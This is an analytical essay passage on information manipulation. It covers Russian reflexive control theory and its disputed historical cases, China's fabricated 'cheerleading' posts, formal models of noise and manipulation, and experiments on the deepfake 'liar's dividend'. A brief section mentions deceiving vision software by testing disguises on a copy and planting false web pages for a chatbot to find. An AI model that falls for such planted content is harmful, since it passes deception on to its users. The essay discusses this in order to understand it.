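Ionov sorted the methods of control into four groups: pressure by force, false information about the situation, interference with how the opponent makes decisions, and changes to the time available to decide. The first group includes ultimatums, limited strikes and declarations of war, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that the opponent decides freely. In 1997 Colonel S. A. Komov published a more detailed list. Thomas's English version has twelve entries, but "overload" appears twice, once for conflicting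 information and once for too many messages. The eleven distinct methods fall into three groups.

| Purpose | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Making the opponent less able to decide or act | Overload | Sends a large amount of conflicting information, or too many messages |
| | Paralysis | Creates the impression of a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot |
| | Exhaustion | Draws the opponent into useless operations before the fighting |
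| Obtaining a particular decision | Deception | Makes the opponent move forces to a threatened region |
| | Provocation | Draws the opponent into an action that helps the initiator |
| | Pacification | Passes off preparations for an attack as routine training |
| | Distraction | Threatens a flank or the rear so that the opponent reconsiders where to operate |
| Weakening resolve, alliances or support | Deterrence | Creates the impression of insurmountable superiority |
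| | Division | Convinces the opponent to act against the interests of its coalition |
| | Suggestion | Offers information that affects the opponent legally, morally or ideologically |
| | Pressure | Discredits a government in the eyes of its people |

Overload, paralysis and exhaustion resemble confusion operations, but only overload clearly works by making the opponent less certain. Paralysis can result from a threat that seems certain to the commander, and exhaustion uses up troops and supplies regardless of what anyone believes. Deterrence is closest to a demoralization operation, because it makes the opponent think success is less likely.

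The methods meant to produce one particular decision generally require the opponent to be confident. Pacification works when a commander firmly believes that the troops across the border are only training. An unsure commander might put the army on alert and ruin the plan.

Chotikul distinguishes "constructive" reflexive control, in which the initiator leads the enemy to a decision that favours the initiator, from "destructive" reflexive control, in which the initiator paralyses or neutralizes the enemy's decision-making procedures. The destructive kind connects the theory to operations that confuse people.

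The two bridges show when the destructive kind is useful. Suppose the defender gains 10 points for sending the reserve to the right bridge, loses 10 for sending it to the wrong one, and gains 4 for holding it halfway, where it can still reach either bridge, but late. The defender should then commit the reserve only when more than 70 percent sure of one bridge. Conflicting reports that leave the defender evenly divided will therefore keep the reserve halfway. If the attacker plans to cross in the south, the reports help the attacker when the defender was 80 percent sure of the south, but hurt when the defender was 80 percent sure of the north, because the reserve would otherwise have gone to the wrong bridge.

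Confusion is therefore a second-best result for an attacker who wants an opponent to make a particular mistake. It is the best result only when the attacker needs delay, since waiting is then the decision the attacker wants. Reflexive control covers more than confusion and usually has a more specific aim. The conflicting Russian accounts of MH17 look like overload, but they would count as reflexive control only if somebody wanted a particular opponent to make a particular decision, such as a government postponing sanctions.

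### The White House broadcast

Russian officers have studied the theory. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) collects definitions from Russian military journals, including a set that *Military Thought* published in 2018. There is much less evidence that particular operations followed the theory.

A frequently told example comes from Thomas's 2004 article. In October 1993 opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building in Moscow, led by the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and the former vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi. According to Thomas, on the day of a huge demonstration in their support, the police let protesters overrun a police communications post. The authorities then used an inactive frequency to broadcast a staged conversation between two senior interior ministry officers about storming the building. One officer said repeatedly, "No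 matter what, get the Chechen. Kill him if you have to." Khasbulatov was a Chechen. Within minutes he and Rutskoi came out on the balcony and asked the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

Thomas concludes that the operation "had indeed worked". His only source is an interior ministry lieutenant who told him the story in Moscow in 1994, and Thomas doesn't say whether the lieutenant took part or heard about it from others. A junior officer might not know what the planners intended, and the story makes his own ministry look good.

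The speech also has a simpler explanation. After days under siege, the leaders saw an immense crowd on their side and may have gone on the offensive because they thought they were winning. The broadcast is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because leaders who expected an assault at any moment had good reason to keep their supporters around the building. If they had done so, someone could have said that the broadcast was meant to keep the crowd there.

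A timed recording or a radio log would show that the broadcast took place. To show that it controlled anyone, researchers would also need a statement made beforehand, in an order or by a participant, of what the leaders were supposed to do, and a witness who was with Khasbulatov and Rutskoi when they heard it. It would also matter whether the two men had already chosen Ostankino as a target.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

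Some Russians, Thomas reports, consider the Strategic Defense Initiative a classic case of American reflexive control. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced this programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and in their view it exhausted the Soviet Union by drawing it into a technological race. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, apparently believed that American information weapons did more than any other weapons to defeat the Soviet Union.

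SDI's existence is well documented, while the story of the White House broadcast relies on a lieutenant's word, but SDI's purpose and effect are in doubt. It counts as reflexive control only if it was an attempt to make Soviet leaders overspend, and if they spent more because of it than they otherwise would have. SDI had an obvious purpose in stopping missiles, and a rival can overspend in response to a sincere project as easily as to a bluff. Soviet generals also had a reason to favour the reflexive control explanation, since blaming a clever enemy was more comfortable for them than blaming the Soviet economy.

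According to a 1999 Russian newspaper article that Thomas cites, the Soviet military ran its own deception by parading fake intercontinental missiles in Moscow, knowing that foreign attachés would report on them, and planting further evidence for Western intelligence services to find. The aim was to get foreign scientists to pursue research that led nowhere. Fake missiles are better evidence of intent to deceive than a real research programme is, but they don't show that any Western scientist wasted time on them.

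### The dispute over its scientific standing

Critics, some of them Russian, say that the theory is unscientific and that people can fit it to any outcome. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, reports that the Russian critics find the model too abstract for practical use and regard any model of an enemy's intentions as ultimately subjective. Lefebvre gave the critics some grounds. He told Chotikul that American society had a "rank of reflection" of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, which was rising, but Chotikul reports no measurement behind either number. She also writes that Soviet experiments had shown reflexive control to be effective without feedback. It can work without feedback, but the person using it then cannot tell whether it did.

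De Kievit's study of Ukraine shows how easily the theory fits events. He added a twelfth method, "disruption", to Komov's eleven and found nine of the twelve in Russia's actions before and during the first months of the 2022 invasion. He counts a 2021 essay by Vladimir Putin as both division and distraction. By his account, most of the methods failed. He argues, for example, that the essay was meant to discourage Ukrainians from volunteering to fight, but notes that the armed forces had so many volunteers that they turned some away. He still concludes that the theory should not be dismissed, because Russia will probably learn from its mistakes. That is prudent advice for an army, but it leaves unclear what evidence would count against the theory.

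Analysts also disagree about which events are examples of reflexive control. De Kievit calls it "very successful" in the 2014 annexation of Crimea, while Saíz Lasheras cites several scholars who found none there. Thomas's 2019 paper extends the label to the publication of Russian military doctrine. It also includes a 2012 phishing campaign that emailed a malicious attachment to supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, a usage that would also cover much ordinary fraud.

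Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela observed in 2020 that Russian writers on hybrid war do not mention reflexive control, and suggested that this silence might mean the whole debate is a form of strategic deception. They acknowledged that this would be difficult to prove. Saíz Lasheras explains the silence more simply, arguing that the theory is about limited contests between decision-makers and is of little use for steering whole societies.

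He defends the theory on the same grounds. He describes reflexive control as a formal model, much like game theory, and says Western commentators have inflated it into a secret weapon. Mathematicians have indeed developed the idea. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) connects ranks of reflexion with the "level-k" models that behavioural economists began publishing in the 1990s. In those models a rank-zero player usually chooses at random, a rank-one player gives the best response to random play, and a rank-two player gives the best response to rank one. Later versions allow for a mixture of ranks and for mistakes that are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. Researchers fit these models to people's choices in experiments, and some versions fit better than others, so the models can turn out to be wrong.

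This is a good answer to the charge that the mathematics is empty, but it gives much less support to the historical cases. In a laboratory game the experimenter knows the payoffs and the available moves and can observe many players, whereas an analyst of the White House story has one event and must guess most of the rest. Western commentators are partly to blame for the theory's breadth, but so is Lefebvre, who wrote in 1967 that all provocation, lying and deception is the result of reflexive control.

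In a Canadian defence study quoted by Saíz Lasheras, Keir Giles and colleagues conclude that reflexive control is complex and fragile, that parts of it are hard to tell from ordinary deception, and that its success is easy to overestimate. Analysts could guard against overestimating it by recording the target, the decision the operators want and the most likely alternative explanation before they know the outcome, and by counting failures as well as successes.

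### What AI could change

Leonenko argued in 1995, long before generative AI, that computers could hinder reflexive control, because a machine that quickly compares large amounts of data may expose a trick. He thought they could also help it, because a computer lacks human intuition. He saw a need to act against reconnaissance equipment and "especially weapons guidance systems", which do not perceive the things a person reacts to.

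Armed forces have already deceived automated systems. Thomas notes in his 2004 article that Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo, and NATO fired at fake targets. De Kievit describes Russian aerial decoys over Ukraine in 2022 that led air defence units to waste ammunition and reveal their positions. Neither case depended on generative AI. De Kievit also counts the hacking of Viasat's satellite network as reflexive control, but it doesn't fit Lefebvre's definition because the attack cut communications without giving anyone grounds for a decision.

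AI could make this kind of deception more precise. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage has its own filter, the patterns it learned in training. An attacker who obtained a copy of the software could privately test thousands of disguises on it, which would be impossible with a human general. The best disguise might still fail if the software in service had changed or if a person checked the footage. Planting false web pages for a chatbot to find applies the same idea to civilian software.

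Modelling a human opponent's filter is more speculative. Thomas describes using commanders' biographies, habits and psychological weaknesses to plan deception. A language model could read everything a general has published, predict the general's reactions to a report and compare hundreds of possible wordings. *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* (2025) proposes that an AI system could learn a model of how a person or population thinks and then design content to steer them, but this proposal is theoretical. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) treats cognitive warfare as a competition over who can make better decisions, and its case study is also hypothetical.

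Better models of people would not remove the underlying difficulty. Suppose an attacker predicts what a general will notice, how the general will interpret it, and what the general will then do, and each prediction is right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right only 51 percent of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin to choose between the two bridges. A general's published work may also be a poor guide to their decisions under pressure. The defender can use the same tools to look for weak links in their own filter, or to list other explanations for a convenient piece of evidence.

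Someone has already used AI to try to bring about one specific decision, with a fake video from March 2022 that showed President Zelenskyy surrendering. Making it apparently required little knowledge of anyone's filter. De Kievit attributes the video's failure to its poor quality and to the real video that Zelenskyy released almost immediately.

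## How flooding hides true information

Flooding means adding so much irrelevant, false or contradictory material that true information becomes hard to find. A government can try it to keep millions of citizens from dwelling on a riot, since it may be unable to delete every report. Reflexive control is less suited to this because it targets someone who makes a particular decision, such as a general choosing which bridge to guard, and a government cannot model millions of people individually.

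### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, treats flooding as a form of censorship. Her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and her later book *Censored* distinguish three methods. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or look for information. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, for example by blocking a website so that readers need special software. Flooding means publishing material to distract, confuse or dilute, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*.

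Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, because they deter people who only mildly want the information but not those who are determined to get it. Suppose one post in ten on a website describes a protest. Someone who reads 30 posts at random has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one about the protest. If the government adds nine irrelevant posts for every existing one, only one in a hundred describes the protest, and the chance falls to 26 percent. A journalist prepared to read 300 posts still has a 95 percent chance. The government has made the news harder to find without deleting anything or lying, and most people will stop reading before they find it.

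In Henry Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Molly Roberts said that friction and flooding divert people from information without making it obvious that censorship has affected them. This helps governments with what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Heavy repression can provoke a backlash and cut off information that a government needs about its own population, as she explained in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*. In her account, the Chinese government therefore uses fear mainly against journalists and opinion leaders, who would make the extra effort to find information, and uses friction and flooding on the busy majority.

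Friction, which makes information harder to reach, fails when people suddenly want the information badly enough. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users got around the block. APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that these people quickly moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political websites. Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel of friction". Flooding probably has the same weakness, because people will search for longer in a crisis, but it gives them no visible block to resent.

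### The fabricated posts

The best evidence on flooding by a government comes from China's "50c party", people who post on social media at the government's direction while posing as ordinary citizens. The name comes from a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents per post. Journalists and most scholars used to think they argued with the government's critics, but nobody had a reliable sample of their posts.

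In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that their writers had reported to the office to claim credit. Government agencies and their staff wrote 99.3 percent of these posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone received 50 cents, or any other fee, per post.

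The researchers sorted posts into five types of content. They also sorted 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party. These posts show what people expected 50c posts to look like.

| Content | Posts by accused users | Leaked Zhanggong posts | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |
| Arguing for or against something | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
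| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | Few | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | 80% | 64% |

Cheerleading covers patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to revolutionary heroes. One leaked post read "I love China". The writers might have reported only their most presentable work to the propaganda office, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from 498 accounts named in the emails. Cheerleading was still the largest category, at 51 percent, and argument made up only 6 percent.

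To find similar accounts elsewhere, King and colleagues looked for those that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. Posing as ordinary citizens, they asked the owners in private messages whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Among those who replied, 59 percent of owners of suspected accounts said yes, compared with 57 percent for accounts known from the leak and 19 percent for a random sample of other accounts. The similar rates for suspected and known accounts are encouraging, but only 6.5 percent of people replied, and the researchers kept the sample size confidential to protect those involved, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the match is.

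King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. (An early draft put it at 488 million, the figure given in the Los Angeles Times' *Who needs censorship?* (2016).) They started with 30,215 leaked posts from one year. They had found 1,031 suspected accounts in Zhanggong, but only 202 of them were in the leak, so they multiplied by 1,031 ÷ 202 to get 154,216 posts for the district. They then scaled this up by the number of Internet users, first to the surrounding province and then to the country.

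The estimate depends heavily on how one counts those users. The rate for Zhanggong is 0.531 posts per user, but the rate applied to the whole country is 0.7255. The rate rises because the provincial total of posts implies about 20 million Internet users, but the next step divides that total by 14.68 million. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million users would give about 328 million posts. Both estimates depend on the assumption that Zhanggong, a district with an unusually rich revolutionary history, is typical. The estimate is good evidence that the operation runs to hundreds of millions of posts, but the exact number deserves little weight.

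Even 448 million posts are a small part of Chinese social media. King and colleagues estimate that about 212 million of them appeared on commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year. The paper gives this share as one post in 178, but those figures work out to about one in 380. So few posts could hardly hide anything if they were spread evenly.

The leaked posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 of them appeared around Qingming, a spring festival for honouring the dead that has often been an occasion for protest. In the summer of 2013, after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email about the incident at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping.

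King and colleagues infer that the posts' main purpose was to change the subject whenever people might gather in the streets. They think the government tolerates complaints about officials because these help it monitor the officials, and avoids arguing with critics because an argument keeps the topic alive. The Shanshan posts support the inference about changing the subject well, but the Qingming posts are weaker evidence, since a propaganda office would probably praise dead heroes on a day for honouring the dead whether or not it feared a protest. Only about a tenth of the leaked posts belong to the two bursts that followed violence. King and colleagues accept that some of the activity may be routine propaganda, and say they could not measure how much the posts distracted people.

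Posts like these distract people but don't necessarily confuse them, because a tribute to revolutionary martyrs gives nobody a reason to doubt that a riot happened in Shanshan.

### Noise and the rational reader

Flooding can also confuse people, even if they reason perfectly and believe no falsehood. Suppose a reader wants to judge how well a government has run the economy. The reader starts with an estimate of zero, meaning an average performance, and an uncertainty of 1, measured as a variance (the square of the standard deviation). The reader then sees a report that gives the true score plus a random error. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025) uses the same division of a message into signal and noise, which comes from communication theory. If both the score and the error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best estimate is the reported score multiplied by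 a weight:

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

remaining variance = prior variance × (1 − weight)

| Noise variance | Weight on the report | Remaining variance | Average estimate if the true score is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The reader's belief is unbiased in both cases, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all the scores the government might have had. But each government has only one score. High noise makes a government that has done badly (−2) look nearly average, and it does the same to one that has done well (+2). Noise therefore benefits whoever has something to hide, without persuading anyone of a false story.

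The calculation assumes that the reader knows how noisy the report is. If the noise rose to 4 and a reader kept using a weight of 0.8, their errors would have a variance of 2.6, compared with 1 if they ignored the report. The reader's initial confidence also matters. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) describes people who update by the correct rule but hold on to a false view because they started out too confident in it. With a prior variance of 0.01, for instance, a reader gives even the clearer report a weight of just 4 percent.

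Real readers can often do better than the example by combining several reports. Sixteen reports with independent errors and a noise variance of 4 each are together as informative as one report with a variance of 0.25. This fails if the reports copy one another, and few people will read sixteen of them. Most would rather use a source they already know, which helps only if that source is reliable.

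### Edmond and Lu's "Creating confusion"

That example didn't include a source for the noise. In *Creating confusion*, Edmond and Lu (2021) ask when a politician would choose to create noise, and whether it would work on citizens who know what the politician is trying to do. In their model, the politician knows the true state of affairs. Each citizen receives a separate noisy signal about that state and wants to act in the way that best fits it. The politician wants to prevent this and can manipulate the signals, but doing so lowers the politician's own payoff.

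Edmond and Lu's game has only one equilibrium (an outcome in which each side is responding as well as it can to the other) where citizens' actions are proportional to their signals. In it, citizens' beliefs are unbiased but noisier than they would be without manipulation. Citizens can correct the average distortion, but they cannot recover all the lost information. By contrast, *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), a model of propaganda before an uprising, describes fully rational citizens as able to reverse the distortion if they can work out how each side chooses its propaganda.

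A simple version of such a game shows why. Let the true score again have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The politician gains the average squared error in citizens' estimates and pays *c* times the squared difference between the true score and the score that the signals are centred on. If citizens multiply their signals by *k*, the politician does best by letting through only a share *m* of the true score, so that a score of −2 comes across as −2*m*. Citizens know this and choose the best *k* in response. In equilibrium both of these equations hold:

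*m* = (*c* − *k*) ÷ (*c* − *k*²)

*k* = *m* ÷ (*m*² + noise variance)

Edmond and Lu interpret social media as making citizens' underlying information more precise while lowering the cost of manipulation. The table applies this to the simple game. Old media are noisy but too costly to manipulate, and new media have a quarter of the noise.

| Media | Noise variance | *c* | *m* | *k* | Citizens' remaining variance | Politician's payoff |
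|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | Prohibitive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New, costly to manipulate | 0.25 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| New, cheap to manipulate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

In the last row, only 12 percent of the true score gets through. Citizens who know this could divide their signals by 0.12 to restore the scale, but that would also magnify the random errors, leaving a noise variance of about 16. They end up knowing almost nothing, even though their underlying information is better than before and they believe nothing false.

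With these numbers, the new media leave citizens worse informed than the old whenever *c* is below 1. The politician gains only when *c* is below about 0.58, because manipulation is itself costly. Between the two values, both sides are worse off than with old media. Edmond and Lu prove that such a threshold exists in general, so citizens lose if the cost of manipulation falls far enough, despite the improvement in their information. Generative AI has lowered the cost of producing false material, but nobody has measured *c*, so we can't tell which side of the threshold any real country is on.

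Manipulation can also backfire. In their 2018 working paper, Edmond and Lu found that this happens when costs do not fall too much and citizens are sufficiently well coordinated, meaning that they care about acting alike. Protest is a clear example, and *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) models a regime that falls only if enough citizens act against it. In the simple game, if the noise variance is 0.01, *c* is 2, and citizens care four times as much about matching one another as about being right, the politician ends up about 5 percent worse off than if manipulation were impossible.

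The politician would like to stop manipulating information but can't, because citizens who expect their signals to understate the truth react to them more strongly. If the politician suddenly let the whole truth through, citizens would be even better informed. Edmond and Lu conclude that the politician would want to invest in a way to prevent manipulation. An independent statistics office might do this. Commitment also changes what a manipulator wants in *Troll Farms* (2024), where the sender fixes a strategy in advance and would not replace every informative message even if doing so were free.

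The model's least realistic assumption is that the politician gains from any error, including one that makes a good record look mediocre. Real politicians usually publicize good news, so people may read their silence as a bad sign. The model also requires citizens to understand exactly what the politician wants and how much manipulation costs. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* instead assumes that citizens take their signals at face value, and defends this as the behaviour of people "overwhelmed by conflicting narratives". Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024) study elections in which only some voters are naive in this way. They find that voter education that helps the electorate choose better candidates may also push political attitudes further apart.

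### When checking becomes cheaper

Citizens in Edmond and Lu's model cannot check anything. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) let citizens check facts, though doing so takes effort, and find, surprisingly, that a sender is less informative when fact-checking is easier.

In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a sender chooses a public rule for what to tell readers before learning whether a statement is true. Any claim that people could verify must be truthful. Readers see the message, form a belief, and decide whether to check it, which takes some readers more effort than others. A reader who thinks the statement has a probability *μ* of being true gains *μ*(1 − *μ*) from checking, which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. If the effort required is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across readers, a quarter of them check in the first case and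 9 percent in the second. Lukyanov and Safaryan argue that bold claims invite scrutiny, so a sender who faces more fact-checkers will prefer to be vague.

This explanation fits poorly with their own equations, in which readers check most when they are least sure, so a vague message would attract more checking than a bold one. The sender's payoff in their model is also highest when the public is certain of the truth, so a sender free to choose would reveal everything, however hard checking was. Any effect in the other direction has to come from the rule about truthful claims. In the 2026 version of the paper, Lukyanov and Safaryan say that the effect is ambiguous when the sender can only show hard evidence or stay silent. They get a clear result by adding a label that nobody can verify, but they only sketch the proof. They also note that without the truthfulness rule, easier checking can make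 a sender more precise.

The idea is still worth testing. It predicts, for example, that official statements will become vaguer after a country gains cheap access to independent news. But it is a weak reason to limit fact-checking, particularly because each reader in the model checks claims alone and doesn't share the results. In practice, one person can check a claim and tell thousands of others, and many people read what a fact-checker they trust has found.

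### Genuine clips among fakes

Flooding can weaken genuine evidence even when people are fairly good at spotting fakes. Suppose a reader accepts 90 percent of genuine video clips and 20 percent of fake ones. As the share of fakes in circulation grows, a clip the reader accepts is less likely to be genuine.

| Clips in circulation | Genuine and accepted | Fake and accepted | Chance that an accepted clip is genuine |
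|---|---|---|---|
| 90% genuine | 81% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% genuine | 9% | 18% | 33% |

The reader is equally good at telling genuine clips from fakes in both rows. But a reader who would once have believed a genuine clip of a massacre now concludes that it is probably fake, which is the right conclusion for someone who knows only that the clip looked real. For 98 percent of the clips they accept to be genuine again, the reader would have to accept only about one fake in 400 instead of one in five. No single fake has to be convincing for this to work, but an operator starting from 900 genuine clips and 100 fakes would need to add 8,000 more fakes.

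The example assumes that the reader meets clips at random, knows what share are fake, and judges each one by its appearance alone. People generally also consider a clip's source. If 99 percent of a broadcaster's clips are genuine, one that the reader accepts is 99.8 percent likely to be genuine, however many fakes are posted elsewhere. This gives an operator a reason to counterfeit the source as well as the footage, as Doppelganger did with its imitation news sites. If half the clips that carry the broadcaster's logo are counterfeit, the chance that an accepted clip is genuine drops to 82 percent. The drop mostly affects readers who see the broadcaster's clips only when strangers repost them, not those who go directly to its website.

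## Dismissing genuine evidence as fake

When fakes are common, viewers may doubt a genuine clip without any prompting, and anyone the clip incriminates has a reason to encourage that doubt. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They were writing about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio or video of something that did not happen. The liar can benefit without making a deepfake, as long as people know that somebody could have made one.

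The argument has four steps:

1. Convincing fakes exist.
2. People know that they exist.
3. A false denial of genuine evidence is therefore more plausible than it used to be.
4. Guilty people therefore escape blame more often.

### Convincing fakes and public awareness

Good evidence shows that convincing fakes exist. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from AI-made images and were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Pavão chose difficult images, so the typical fake may be easier to spot. Tech Policy Press reported that long, highly realistic video clips were outpacing detection, based on the 2025 cases of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts.

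Most Americans had heard of deepfakes even before the tools for making them became widely available. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found in *The Liar's Dividend* that 22 percent of their respondents in February 2021 had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 percent in November 2022. The two groups came from different survey platforms, which may account for some of the difference.

Knowing about fakes may also affect how people watch videos. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers' eye movements depended on whether they judged a clip to be real, but not significantly on whether it was actually real. However, the experimenters had asked them to make that judgment, which people scrolling through a feed may not do.

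### How much a denial should help

Denials worked long before deepfakes, partly because people take silence as a sign of guilt. Suppose innocent politicians deny a fake clip 95 percent of the time, and guilty ones deny a genuine clip 60 percent of the time. The table shows how sure a viewer should then be that a clip is genuine.

| Share of such clips that are genuine | Belief if the politician stays silent | Belief if the politician denies it |
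|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 85% |
| 60% | 92% | 49% |

Claiming that a clip is fake helps more than staying silent, even when only one clip in ten is fake. As fakes become more common, this advantage roughly triples, and only that increase supports the argument that deepfakes make denials more effective. An experiment that compares denial with silence measures the whole advantage, including the part that existed before fakes spread.

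The gap also depends on guilty people sometimes keeping quiet. If they denied genuine clips 95 percent of the time too, a denial would carry no information, and belief would stay at 90 or 60 percent. The guilty would still benefit from the spread of fakes, but not from their denials.

### Experiments on politicians who cry fake

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the dismissal appealed to general uncertainty about what is real, and the other blamed political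 opponents.

Two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 participants, compared video clips with text transcripts of the same clips. The table shows the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with support when the politician stayed silent.

| Dismissal | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
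| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

For text, the effect is large enough to matter in politics. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of those who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a dismissal. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own side, and by 0.17 even among people from the other party.

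Another experiment, with 2,996 participants, comes closest to testing whether the existence of fakes makes a denial more effective. It compared three replies to a written report: an apology, a plain denial, and the dismissal that appeals to uncertainty. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the dismissal than after the apology, but only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.167). Mentioning misinformation may therefore add little to a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now than they once did, which their experiment could not test.

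It is also unclear whether the dismissals worked by changing what people believed. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. The share who believed it fell from 44 percent to 36 percent after the appeal to uncertainty and to 35 percent after the attack on opponents. Some people may also have liked a politician who fought back. In a separate experiment, the same team found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

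The difference between text and video may arise because people trust what they see. It may also arise because the politicians made a bolder claim about the videos. They said that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas they said only that the text story was untrue.

### Whether video still resists

Those experiments ended before AI video became realistic, and later research gives less reason to rely on video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their speech, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the legislator's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read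 the apology, and were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

This is a large effect, but an apology confirms the accusation, so a politician who apologizes should look worse than one who says almost anything else. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from people doubting the video. The other five-sixths could just be the damage that confessing does to a politician's image. The experiment had no group in which the legislator stayed silent, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

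In an earlier experiment, people doubted a genuine video when the accusation came from someone else. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of the European commissioner Frans Timmermans talking about climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that only called it inaccurate. Both fact-checks lowered the video's credibility, and the effect was still there three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, the average rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Support for the climate policy did not change.

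Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but it did about as much damage. This accusation worked on video when most of the politicians' denials did not, possibly because a fact-checker, unlike a politician in a scandal, has no obvious motive to lie.

Some viewers dismiss real videos as fake even when no one has called them fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

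We can therefore no longer safely assume that false denials fail against video evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between denial and silence with viewers used to current AI video, which is the experiment most likely to settle the question.

### Uncertain viewers and deceived viewers

A well-known early result suggested that deepfakes mainly cause doubt. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump, and asked whether Obama had really said the words. Roughly one in six believed he had, and about a third were unsure. The unsure participants also tended to trust news on social media less.

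The deepfake caused only part of that uncertainty. More than a quarter of participants were unsure even after watching the full version, in which the actor Jordan Peele reveals the trick. The clip was already famous, and the insult was out of character for Obama, so a less familiar, more plausible fake might have deceived more people.

Later experiments have mostly measured credibility and reputations rather than uncertainty, so they don't directly replicate the result. But they suggest that deepfakes can do more than cause doubt. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not.

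Spotting a fake doesn't fully protect a viewer. The science news site PsyPost describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports a similar problem with a fake confession. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler therefore argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers should measure false beliefs and attitudes separately from credibility. A viewer who answers "not sure" when asked whether a video is real may already think less of the politician in it.

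### Genuine footage that people called AI-made

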